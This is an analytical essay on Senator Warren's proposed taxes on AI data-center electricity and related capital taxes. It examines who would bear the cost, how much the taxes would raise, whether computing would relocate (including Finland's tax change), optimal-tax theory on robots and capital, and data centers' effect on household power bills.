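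Some AI companies would pass the tax on faster than others. Demirer and colleagues found that sellers of closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, usually keep the launch price for as long as they sell the model. Weighted by use, closed-model prices changed in only 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open models, which any company can host. Some open models have more than 20 competing hosts. A closed-model developer such as Anthropic would probably absorb the tax at first and account for it when pricing its next model. Hosts of open models compete more on price, so they would be less able to absorb it.

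Business customers might not notice the tax. In *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reported Ramp data on the price that American businesses pay for a million tokens, the units of text that models process. The price fell by 41 percent from its peak in March to 68 cents in September, partly because AI companies cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. At that pace, about three days of falling prices would offset a 0.8 percent increase. Prices would still be higher than without the tax, and falling prices make it harder for a weak operator to recover a new cost. Roytburg noted that Morgan Stanley sees risks in up to $300 billion of bonds that finance data centers, often built before the builder has found a tenant. Some operators of these data centers cannot afford the tax, although Warren wants to tax companies that can.

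Even if AI companies passed the whole tax on to customers, most would pay little. A small firm that spends $1,000 a month on AI would pay at most about $8 more. According to Roytburg, the heaviest 1 percent of Ramp's customers spend about $7,200 per employee per month, and their bills would rise by about $60 per employee. These are upper limits, since the price of an AI service also covers salaries, marketing and profit. A tax of ten cents per kilowatt-hour would make these increases ten times as large, enough to matter to a company with thousands of heavy users.

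The tax would add very little to the cost of running a free chatbot, and the company would have no price to raise to cover it. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax on that answer would be 0.0006 cents. If someone sent 100 such messages every day, the company would pay about 22 cents more a year.

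People other than AI's direct customers also bear the cost. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel explain that AI is an input into other goods and services, so a tax on each use of a model can spread across the economy. A tax on the electricity AI uses can spread in the same way. An insurer that uses AI to process claims might charge slightly higher premiums, pay its shareholders slightly less or give smaller raises.

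Warren is right that the tax would reach AI companies "directly" in the sense that they would send in the money, at least where they run their own data centers, but that does not settle who would bear the cost. The Senate staff paper, which develops Wyden's tax on data-center receipts, has the same weakness when it predicts that companies "most able to pay" would primarily bear the tax. That is quite likely in the short run, because those companies own much of the existing equipment, but less likely over a decade, when customers would probably bear most of the cost.

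### How much would it raise?

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. A tax of one cent on each would have raised $1.9 billion, close to the $1.76 billion that Salinas projects. The study's central forecast is 464 billion kilowatt-hours in 2028, which would bring in $4.6 billion, and 649 billion in 2030, which would bring in $6.5 billion. The 2030 forecast ranges from 521 billion to 843 billion and covers all data-center computing except cryptocurrency mining, not only AI.

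Warren hasn't put a price on her jobs guarantee, but employing one million people full time at $15 an hour would cost $31.2 billion a year in wages, before health insurance, supervisors or materials. At 2024 consumption, the one-cent tax would pay the wages of about 62,000 people. Paying all one million would require a rate of about 16 cents, almost twice what Epoch AI's site pays for power. At the consumption forecast for 2030, a little under 5 cents would be enough, but much of the revenue would have to come from the industry's growth, which the tax would make more expensive.

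Gordon and Patel see a conflict between raising revenue and slowing adoption in any tax that singles out AI. If the tax sharply reduces AI use, it shrinks its own base and reduces the gains from growth. A tax that raises a lot of money can probably do little to slow AI down, so a lawmaker who promises both a large fund for workers and slower automation is unlikely to deliver both.

The severity of the conflict depends on how strongly users respond to price. The table applies different taxes to the electricity that data centers used in 2024. It assumes that every site has the costs in Epoch AI's model, that operators pass on the whole tax, and that electricity use falls in proportion to computing. The third column uses an elasticity of demand of 1, close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues. The last column uses 5, a deliberately high figure that might apply if computing could easily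 move abroad.

| Tax per kWh | Rise in cost of compute | Fall in use and yearly revenue, elasticity of 1 | Fall in use and yearly revenue, elasticity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.8% | 1%; $1.9 billion | 4%; $1.8 billion |
| 10 cents | 8% | 8%; $18 billion | 33%; $13 billion |
| 30 cents | 25% | 20%; $46 billion | 67%; $19 billion |
| 60 cents | 50% | 33%; $77 billion | 87%; $15 billion |

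Under either assumption, a one-cent tax raises little and hardly affects AI. With the lower elasticity, revenue keeps rising even at rates that cut computing by a third, so a tax could raise a large sum and slow AI considerably. Gordon and Patel's warning about a shrinking tax base applies fully only in the last column, where revenue peaks at about 30 cents and then falls.

The calculation is rough, especially at the higher rates, which are far outside the range covered by the evidence on demand. It also omits the income and profit taxes the government would lose if less computing slowed economic growth, a loss City Journal would emphasize. At ten cents or more, that loss could cancel much of the new revenue.

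### Would computing move abroad?

Senator Rounds told Roll Call that a taxed AI industry "goes elsewhere," and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, agrees. Its paper *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a tax would send investment to other countries rather than slow AI worldwide, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that attract data centers. As evidence, it says that AI firms have begun to look abroad as American policymakers resist construction. But a company that can't get permission to build has a much stronger reason to leave than one whose costs rise by 1 percent.

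Finland's large data centers used to pay a low electricity tax rate meant mainly for industry. In April 2025 the government proposed raising it from 0.05 to 2.24 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Finland Floats Hike in Electricity Tax for Data Centers, Mines* (2025). The increase is about 2.5 American cents per kilowatt-hour, two and a half times the rate in Salinas's bill. In Epoch AI's model, it would add about 2 percent to the cost of compute.

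The industry reacted much as Rounds would have predicted. Computer Weekly reported that the trading firm XTX Markets was reviewing its long-term investment plans in Finland because of the proposal. By November, Google had paused its expansion there (Kavanagh 2025, *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax*). The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres warned that large data centers are "highly sensitive to energy pricing" and that Sweden's market had slowed after the country reduced its own incentives.

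Finland's parliament went ahead and passed the change in December 2025, and it took effect on July 1, 2026, with a tax credit planned to compensate some data centers, according to IEA's *Lowering electricity tax level of class II*. On September 1 the government also dropped its plans for new support. Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026) quotes the finance minister's view that investment in Finland did not depend on tax subsidies, and it quotes no threats to leave in response.

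Eight days later, Google (2026) announced it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland over the next two years, its largest single investment in Europe. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) puts the total at more than $30 billion when projects by Microsoft and TikTok are included. A study for the Finnish Data Center Association forecasts €16.5 billion to €32 billion of construction by 2030, according to Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026).

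The Finnish case is strong evidence that a tax of this size does not drive an industry out, and it shows that a company's threat to leave may be partly a bargaining position. It is weaker evidence that the tax had no effect, because nobody knows how much Google would have invested at the old rate, and the industry association has an interest in forecasting a boom. The taxes also differ, since Finland moved data centers from the low industrial rate to its standard rate, while Warren's tax would be an extra charge on data centers alone.

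Google's announcement indicates that spare grid capacity and access to carbon-free power mattered more. The company is building mostly in the north, where the grid has both, and it signed a 22-year agreement to buy electricity from a nuclear plant. Elsewhere in Europe, nearly two-thirds of new data-center capacity is going outside the five traditional markets because of waits for grid connections and a lack of land, according to The Next Web's *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*. The price of power does influence some decisions. The French AI developer Mistral chose Sweden for a €1.2 billion project partly because electricity there is relatively cheap, according to interface, a European technology-policy think tank.

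A rough comparison shows that connection speed usually matters more to an operator than the tax. Apart from electricity, the site in Epoch AI's model costs about $22 million a day, whether or not it is running. If a finished site waited three or four days for its grid connection, the idle equipment would cost as much as a year of a one-cent tax. A six-month delay in Brazil would therefore cost an operator far more than paying that tax in Texas. A ten-cent tax would cost the site about $710 million a year, which equals the cost of about a month's delay. At that rate, a country that could connect a site as fast as the United States would be a serious competitor.

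Few other countries could soon take over much of the United States' data-center work. At the end of September 2025, companies were building more than 23 gigawatts of data-center capacity worldwide, about three quarters of it in the United States, according to *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold 2026). The United Arab Emirates has money and energy, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* warned in April that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Moving a data center abroad also wouldn't make more chips available, because data centers in every country draw on the same limited supply.

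Export rules also make it harder to move data centers abroad. The Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and to much of the Middle East, including the Emirates, in 2023. The federal government has since revised the rules several times, so a company planning a site abroad has to consider what future administrations will allow. The rules make it especially unlikely that an American developer would move to China, the destination that worried Rounds most. He also feared that a taxed American industry would fall behind even if it stayed. That could happen, but the tax would raise the cost of compute by 0.8 percent, which is very small compared with the price changes AI companies already absorb.

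A company can train a model far from the people who will use it. Inference, the work of running a finished model, is harder to move because it depends more on fast connections to users. S&P Global (2026) expects inference to be the main use of AI data centers by the end of the decade. Data centers in northern Mexico could still give customers in Texas quick answers. A tax on electricity used in the United States would not cover that computing, and the Senate staff paper left the treatment of foreign data centers that serve Americans for "further consideration."

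Warren's assurance that the country would stay competitive is therefore plausible for a tax of one or two cents, but doubtful for one of ten cents or more. The smaller tax would pay for little of what she wants to fund.

### Could companies split their sites?

A size threshold, such as the one megawatt in Salinas's bill, rewards companies for staying below it, but the reward is small with a flat tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour. A company using a steady megawatt would owe $87,600 a year, about 1 percent of the cost of providing that much computing in Epoch AI's model. Breaking up a large site to avoid the tax would cost far more in extra land, grid connections and staff.

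A steeply graduated tax would be harder to defend. If sites above 100 megawatts owed ten cents per kilowatt-hour and smaller ones owed one cent, the owner of the one-gigawatt site Epoch AI describes could save about $640 million a year by splitting it into ten. If the law counted each building, electricity meter or subsidiary as a separate data center, the owner might be able to do this without moving any servers.

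Congress could prevent this by counting everything a company controls together. The Senate staff paper suggests special accounting rules for operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets and for customers that spend at least $2 billion a year on data-center services. Those thresholds apply to the whole company, so dividing a campus would not help it stay below them. The staff would also include data centers that the largest companies finance or guarantee without owning. Otherwise, a company could transfer its buildings to a partner and keep using them.

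## Does economics support taxing machines more heavily?

Warren claims that the tax code penalizes companies for hiring people and rewards them for buying equipment. An employer owes payroll tax of 7.65 percent on a worker's pay (6.2 percent for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare). On a $50,000 salary, the tax is $3,825, so the worker costs the firm $53,825 before benefits. Suppose a $53,000 machine could do the same work for a year before wearing out. The firm would save $825 by buying it, even though the machine costs $3,000 more than the worker's salary.

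Payroll tax takes a smaller share of the highest salaries because the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. On a $300,000 salary, the employer owes about 5.3 percent. If American workers built the machine, its price may also include some payroll tax.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) doubts that firms face a penalty at all. Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that economists generally expect workers to bear the employer's payroll tax through lower pay. If workers bear all of it, the same worker would earn $53,825 without the tax, and the firm would still buy the machine.

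Wages don't always adjust that far. An employer can't cut the pay of someone who already earns the minimum wage. Michel also writes that the tax changes how much people work, and if some work less, labor becomes scarcer and employers bear part of the cost. So the penalty is real but usually smaller than 7.65 percent. The economist Brian Albrecht strongly opposes taxing AI, but in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) he agrees with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that the tax code favors machines. He wants Congress to fix that before it invents a new tax.

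### Is expensing a tax break?

Companies pay tax on profit, so they deduct their costs from revenue first. They deduct wages in the year they pay them, and expensing lets them do the same with equipment. Under the 2025 tax law, companies can expense equipment, research and development, and factories, but according to Michel they must still deduct the cost of most other buildings over three to four decades. A company can therefore expense a data center's servers, but normally not the building itself.

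Expensing lets a company take its deductions sooner but doesn't change their total. A profitable company that expenses $1 million of servers saves $210,000 in tax right away at the 21 percent corporate rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same amount in five yearly installments of $42,000. At 5 percent interest, those installments are worth about $191,000 today, so expensing gains the company about $19,000, or just under 2 percent of the servers' price.

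Deducting the full cost of an investment immediately, known as expensing, cancels the corporate tax on an investment that earns only the minimum return investors require, which economists call the normal return. Suppose investors require 5 percent and a company spends $100 on equipment that will bring in $105 a year later. The deduction saves the company $21 in tax, so it puts in only $79. A year later it pays 21 percent of the $105 in tax and keeps $82.95, which is 5 percent more than $79. If the equipment brought in $130 instead, the government would collect $27.30, which is more than the $21 it gave up plus interest. Expensing therefore exempts the normal return and taxes only the return above it, which is called economic rent.

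Michel regards this as equal treatment, as does Watson in the Tax Foundation paper *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. They are right that the deduction by itself gives equipment no advantage over wages inside the firm.

Borrowing does give the company a subsidy, because it can also deduct interest, within limits. If the company in the example borrowed its $79 at 5 percent, it would owe $3.95 in interest and save another 83 cents in tax, so an investment that only broke even before that deduction would become profitable. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, that a tax would fall on rents alone if it allowed full expensing but no interest deduction. American companies get both, which matters for AI because the industry is borrowing heavily to build data centers.

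### The estimate of 25 percent and 5 percent

The best-known evidence for Warren's view is Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was 25.5 percent, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

They measured the tax on labor as the gap between what a worker costs a firm and what the worker gets. They counted both halves of the payroll tax, 15.3 percent of pay, because the gap is the same whichever side bears it. They added an average income tax of about 10 percent and assumed workers value a dollar of benefits such as health insurance at 65 cents. Counting the public benefits that people lose when they take a job would raise the rate to as much as 33.5 percent.

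For equipment, they calculated how much a machine must earn before tax to give investors the return they require after tax. That amount depends on the corporate rate, the timing of deductions, whether the company borrows, and the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay. They did the calculation separately for corporations and for businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves, then averaged the results, weighted by each group's share of investment.

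The 2017 tax law allowed full expensing only through 2022, after which the share of an investment's cost that companies could deduct immediately fell by 20 percentage points a year. The 2025 law restored full expensing permanently. Acemoglu and colleagues had assumed that firms expected the rules at the time to last, so their 5 percent figure probably fits 2026 better than it fit 2024.

Michel argues that the figure is low largely because it doesn't account for timing, since a company that deducts more now pays more later. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on the paper when it came out, had a similar worry. The authors estimated the corporate tax rate from taxes actually paid, which fall temporarily when companies take large early deductions.

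This objection has some force against the 10 percent figure for the 2010s, but very little against the 5 percent figure. Under full expensing, the corporate rate drops out of the authors' formula for equipment that shareholders finance, as it did in the $105 example, leaving only the shareholders' own taxes. For equipment bought with borrowed money, a higher corporate rate would lower the estimate because the interest deduction would be worth more. Watson's own account also supports a low figure, since he writes that a full and immediate deduction reduces the marginal tax rate on break-even investments to zero.

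The objection about investors' taxes is also weak as a criticism of the estimate. Michel points out that a corporation pays 21 percent and its shareholders up to 23.8 percent on what is left, for a total of about 40 percent, close to the top federal rate of 40.8 percent on wages. But Acemoglu and colleagues had already counted taxes on dividends, capital gains and interest. They found that households directly held only 37 percent of corporate shares in 2018, and assumed the rest was in funds and accounts that owed no further tax. Owners who keep shares until death never pay tax on the gains.

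Michel's case is stronger on average tax rates. He cites a Treasury estimate that federal tax on labor averages 17 percent, and work by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that puts average rates on investment between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. Those rates include tax on large profits, while the 5 percent figure describes an investment barely worth making. The average rate is the right one for judging whether AI companies pay enough tax. But Warren's claim that the code encourages firms to replace people depends on the marginal rate, which applies to the next machine a firm might buy. She is right that the code taxes labor more heavily at that margin.

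### Do tax breaks for equipment cost jobs?

A lighter tax on equipment would not necessarily destroy jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues worry about what they call "so-so automation," which displaces a worker but saves the firm almost nothing. The $53,000 machine is an example, because the firm gains only $825 from it. If the displaced worker can't find another job, the country loses much more than that in output.

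"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates that the best tax rates would be 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. In its model, moving to those rates would raise employment by about 4 percent and labor's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. People would gain the equivalent of a 0.38 percent rise in consumption, which is modest for such a large reform.

These rates are sensitive to the assumptions. An earlier draft, which Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarized, recommended 22 percent on capital and 9 percent on labor. The most disputed assumption is how much savers reduce the supply of capital when its return falls. The authors used an elasticity of 0.65, slightly below the 0.7 they used for labor. Zwick cited estimates for capital between 6 and 14. Robert Hall of Stanford thought anything below 1 was extremely low, because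 wealthy people supply most capital and respond differently from ordinary savers. He suggested that if the supply were perfectly elastic, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, about the rate the authors had measured for the 2010s.

Acemoglu replied that capital may be very elastic for a single firm but much less so for the whole economy. He is right, and the high estimates come from a short-lived tax incentive for long-lived equipment, which is a poor guide to the effects of a permanent tax. Still, there is too much disagreement about the elasticity for 26.65 percent to be a sound target for Congress.

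Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato found more direct evidence by comparing American counties whose industries gained a lot from faster tax deductions with counties whose industries gained little. Investment rose 3.3 percent more and employment 2 percent more in the first group, while wages didn't change. Firms that bought more equipment apparently needed more people to run it. Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found that such firms hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones.

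These results count against Warren's claim that the incentive leads companies to fire people, at least for workers as a whole. Watson cites a study of 17 countries in which industrial robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours, though it also found some harm to low-skilled workers. All of this evidence concerns older equipment, and AI may replace more of the work that skilled employees do.

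### The case against taxing inputs

The free-market objection to Warren's taxes draws on two results from the theory of taxation. In the first, from 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should not tax the goods firms use to make other goods, even if all its other taxes distort people's choices.

For example, a tax on ovens leads a baker to use fewer ovens and more labor, so the same bread takes more resources to make. Taxes on bread and income can raise the same money while leaving the baker free to choose the cheapest method. If the government also wants to help poor people, it can pay them out of that revenue.

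Computing is largely an input of this kind. Economic Forces lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection among the uses of computing, and Albrecht counts a levy on data-center electricity as one form of compute tax. Michel adds that a tax on inputs builds up as goods pass from firm to firm, so the final burden depends on the number of production stages. A sales tax on a household's chatbot subscription would not conflict with the theorem, because the household is the final consumer.

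The result holds only if the government can tax different goods and different kinds of labor at different rates. The government must also be able to tax away any pure profits that competition has not eliminated, and prices must reflect harms such as pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the theorem applies once a government has set its other taxes correctly. If taxes on labor are too high, a tax that discourages automation can improve matters.

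None of these conditions fully holds in the United States. Congress can't set different tax rates for a bookkeeper and an electrician who earn the same income. Some technology companies earn large profits from market power, and the federal government has no general tax on consumption. Diamond and Mirrlees therefore give a good reason to be suspicious of an electricity tax, but they don't prove that every such tax is harmful.

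The theorem also doesn't measure how much a tax wastes. Economists often approximate the waste as half the elasticity of demand, times total spending, times the square of the tax as a share of the price. If every American data center had the costs in Epoch AI's model, computing would have cost about $230 billion in 2024. With an elasticity of 1, a one-cent electricity tax would then waste about $8 million a year while raising $1.9 billion. A ten-cent tax would waste about $800 million a year, because the waste grows with the square of the tax.

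The true loss would be larger if AI brings benefits that its buyers don't pay for. For example, Albrecht says, chipmakers might learn from one another's experience, or cheap computing might lead to unexpected inventions elsewhere. He suggests that it might then be best to subsidize computing instead of taxing it, but he is skeptical of such arguments because anyone can assert a hidden benefit or harm. Even a loss ten times as large would be small compared with the revenue from a one-cent tax.

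### The case against taxing capital

Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 concluded that a government should eventually stop taxing the return to capital. The effect of such a tax compounds over time. At a 5 percent return, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. A 40 percent tax on each year's return reduces it to 3 percent, and the $100 grows to $243. The tax reduces what the saver can buy by 44 percent after 30 years and by 68 percent after 60.

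A tax on capital also hurts workers if people respond by saving less, because companies then buy fewer tools and wages fall. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax on capital is zero even for a government that cares only about workers who own no capital. Michel and Albrecht both rely on this reasoning. Michel cites a review in which 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That would be far larger than the increase of about a third of 1 percent that the standard textbook model implies.

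Albrecht goes further than the theory when he writes that a government shouldn't tax capital even in the short run. In Chamley's model, the best policy taxes capital heavily at first, since its owners have already built it and can't undo the decision. Korinek and Lockwood explain that governments still avoid a one-time levy on existing wealth because it looks like expropriation and would give investors reason to fear another.

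Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning challenged the long-run result in a 2020 paper, using Chamley's and Judd's own models. In Judd's model, they proved that the tax on capital should remain positive and substantial forever if people are not very willing to shift spending from one period to another (an elasticity below 1, where many estimates lie). If people are more willing, the best tax falls to zero, but this may take centuries. In Chamley's model, the tax can stay at the legal maximum indefinitely.

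The Chamley–Judd result no longer settles the matter, because legislators can't plan around a tax rate that reaches zero only after several hundred years. The concern behind it remains valid, since taxes on the normal return discourage saving, and Korinek and Lockwood still conclude that a consumption tax is better. Their proof unrealistically assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. They also find that some tax on the normal return becomes worthwhile if a government can't raise its consumption tax far enough. The United States, which has only state and local sales taxes, may be in that position.

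### When would a tax on robots make sense?

Several economists have modeled economies in which the conditions behind the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem fail, and most of them find a case for a small tax on labor-replacing machines. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy with routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government sees what people earn but not what they could earn. If it supports low earners generously, a worker with high hourly pay may work only a few hours a week to qualify. A robot tax reduces this incentive by narrowing the gap in hourly pay between the two groups, which lets the government support routine workers more generously.

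In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after, and then zero. The tax is meant to help workers who chose a routine occupation before automation arrived and can't retrain. Younger people can still choose other work, and a permanent tax would weaken their reason to do so. Each future government would be tempted to keep the tax despite the promise to end it, because by then another generation would have chosen occupations.

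Rebelo and colleagues reject Bill Gates's reason for taxing robots, which was to replace the revenue lost when a machine takes over a taxed job. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the economy. They derived a formula for the best tax from evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels. In the published version of their paper, the tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also showed that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

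Acemoglu and colleagues support the largest tax, 10.15 percent, for as long as Congress leaves other taxes unchanged. It would apply only to machines doing tasks in which people still have an advantage, so a firm would automate such a task only if doing so cut costs by more than 10.15 percent. They estimate that the tax would raise employment by 1.14 percent.

Such a tax would be very hard to collect. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who also commented on the paper, asked how tax officials could tell which tasks a piece of software affects, since some software replaces workers and some helps them. Companies would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. Zwick noted that consultants already reclassify parts of buildings so that clients can deduct them faster. Acemoglu accepted that the idea needed more thought and said that reducing both payroll taxes and the tax advantages of capital would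 make the tax unnecessary. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines harms from AI that might justify specific taxes, cites scholars who consider robot and automation taxes hard to define, administer and justify.

The models of robots may not apply to AI, because a language model may do a lawyer's drafting rather than a factory worker's welding. If AI mainly reduces the pay of high earners, taxing it would protect them and could widen inequality. For this reason, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka distinguish between cognitive and manual workers in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026). They find that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which may happen once AI can replace them in many tasks.

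### What if AI replaces most labor?

Korinek and Lockwood look further ahead, to an economy in which labor earns a shrinking share of income. They show that the most a government could collect by taxing labor shrinks with it:

*largest labor-tax revenue as a share of output = labor's share ÷ (1 + elasticity of labor supply × labor's share)*

With an elasticity of 0.7 and a labor share of 60 percent, a tax on labor could raise at most about 42 percent of output. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output in total taxes. If labor's share fell below roughly 30 percent, no tax on labor could raise that much. At a labor share of 10 percent, the most it could raise is about 9 percent of output.

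As labor's share of income falls, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. They calculate that replacing all current American taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. They would allow taxes on AI services only when households buy them. They write that a tax on business computing at that stage "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution," a line Reason Foundation quotes to argue against the idea.

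They favor compute taxes only in a later and more speculative economy, where autonomous AI systems produce most output and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital each year, which equals the rate at which people discount the future.

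The United States has not reached even the first of these stages. Michel (2026) reports in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that labor's share of national income has stayed around 70 percent for almost a century. Acemoglu and colleagues found that labor's share in private business fell from 63 to 56 percent between 1980 and 2017, using a measure that doesn't subtract the wear on equipment. On either measure, labor still earns most of the income.

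Korinek and Lockwood mention one reason to tax compute now rather than later. In other work, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that a tax on labor-replacing technology can lead inventors to design tools that help workers instead, and Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes could have the same effect. This works only while labor is still valuable. The argument doesn't establish what the rate should be, and a tax on all computing would also make the helpful tools more expensive.

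| Model | What it would tax | Rate | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Machines that replace routine workers | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades from 2018 |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots | 1% to 3.7% of value | Now, possibly falling as automation spreads |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Machines in tasks where people still have an advantage | 10.15% | While other taxes stay as they are |
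| Korinek and Lockwood | The capital of autonomous AI systems | About 4% a year | Only if such systems dominate the economy |

### Which of Warren's taxes does the theory oppose?

Raising the corporate tax rate is the easiest of these proposals to defend on economic grounds. As long as companies can expense equipment, a higher rate falls mainly on economic rent. At 28 percent, the company in the earlier example would put in $72, keep $75.60 and still earn its 5 percent, so City Journal's warning about taxes that lower the return on investment applies much less to this tax than to others. There is still some risk, because companies may move their most profitable activities abroad, and those losing money can't use their deductions right away. But because a higher rate would do little to discourage ordinary investment, it would also do nothing to correct the bias that Warren complains about.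 It would also make borrowing to buy equipment slightly more attractive.

Warren's promise to close loopholes could mean different things. If she means ending expensing, the theory is against it, because it would tax the normal return. With deductions spread over five years, servers would have to earn about 2.4 percent more to be worth buying. This would raise the cost of compute by about 1.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for a one-cent electricity tax. If she means denying interest deductions on equipment that a company has already expensed, Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning supports her.

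Higher capital gains taxes and wealth taxes both fall on ordinary saving as well as on exceptional profits. Chamley and Judd's reasoning counts against taxing ordinary saving, though it has had less authority since Straub and Werning's paper. It gives little reason not to tax a founder whose shares are worth a thousand times what he put in. Bunn and Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, expect existing taxes to collect part of such fortunes when investors sell their shares, but that will not happen if the owner keeps the shares until death.

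The electricity tax has the least support. It falls on an input and taxes computing that helps a nurse at the same rate as computing that replaces a clerk, so it is a poor substitute for the robot taxes in the models. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, it would raise the cost of compute by a smaller percentage than most of the rates in the table, and the waste would be minor. At ten cents, the percentage increase would exceed every rate in the table except the one Acemoglu and colleagues propose for a much narrower set of machines. Warren would have a better argument if data centers harm other people without paying for it, because Korinek and Lockwood, like most economists, favor taxing that kind of harm.

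## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Higher electricity bills are the most specific harm that Warren attributes to data centers.

### Where the 267 percent comes from

Warren's figure of "as much as 267%" for families near large data centers comes from Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (2025), which analyzed the wholesale prices utilities pay power producers. PolitiFact's fact-check, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), traced the figure to Bloomberg and explained that the analysis used prices at individual points on the grid, called nodes. At some nodes near data centers, power cost 267 percent more in April 2025 than in April 2020.

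That is an extreme value from an analysis of tens of thousands of locations, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). The increase also looks larger because it is measured from April 2020, the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, when demand for power was weak and natural gas was unusually cheap.

Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, which also covers transmission, local distribution and taxes. Kenneth Gillingham, a Yale economist, told PolitiFact that supply makes up about 30 to 50 percent of the bill. If that part rose by 267 percent and nothing else changed, the whole bill would rise by 80 to 134 percent. Most customers' bills would rise less than that, because utilities buy power at many nodes and often under long contracts.

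The op-ed's phrase "electricity costs" is slightly ambiguous, but Warren applied it to families in a sentence about utility bills. She was explicit on June 5, when she posted on X that people's "electricity bills" had gone up by as much as 267 percent. PolitiFact rated the post Mostly False. Her office pointed to reports by CBS News and Fortune that had made the same mistake.

Federal data show smaller but still large increases. Average residential electricity prices rose 42 percent nationwide in five years. Between March 2021 and March 2026, they rose 94 percent in Washington, D.C., 74 percent in Maryland, 73 percent in Maine and 58 percent in New York. Maine has few data centers, so something else must explain most of its increase.

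### Why a new data center can raise or lower bills

A power network costs nearly the same to run whether customers use a little electricity or a lot. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in network costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million a year in costs, the utility spreads $1.1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the charge falls to 9.2 cents. If the data center instead needs new lines and substations that add $400 million a year, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

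The charge stays at 10 cents if the data center adds exactly $200 million in costs, which is 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour it buys. A new customer lowers the average charge when it adds less cost per kilowatt-hour than existing customers pay. A data center that connects where the network has spare capacity can easily lower the charge, while one that needs a long new transmission line may not.

Households fare worst when a utility builds for a data center that closes early or never opens. In the example, the remaining customers would have to pay $1.4 billion for 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

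Generation is different because extra demand can raise the price of power that everyone was already buying. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the market price. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) reports average running costs of $47 per megawatt-hour for gas-fired units and $356 for oil-fired units. If a new data center forces the operator to start an average oil unit when an average gas unit would have been enough, the price of all power in that hour's market rises more than sevenfold. Such hours are uncommon, but a few of them can add a lot to a year's costs.

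Kay and his co-authors, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used this logic to estimate the effect of existing data centers. For each hour from 2021 to 2025, they calculated the cheapest way to meet demand in each region, then repeated the calculation without the data centers. They found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide, and by much more in regions where data centers cluster. Supply makes up 30 to 50 percent of a bill, so the average increase in bills nationwide is roughly 0.6 to 3 percent.

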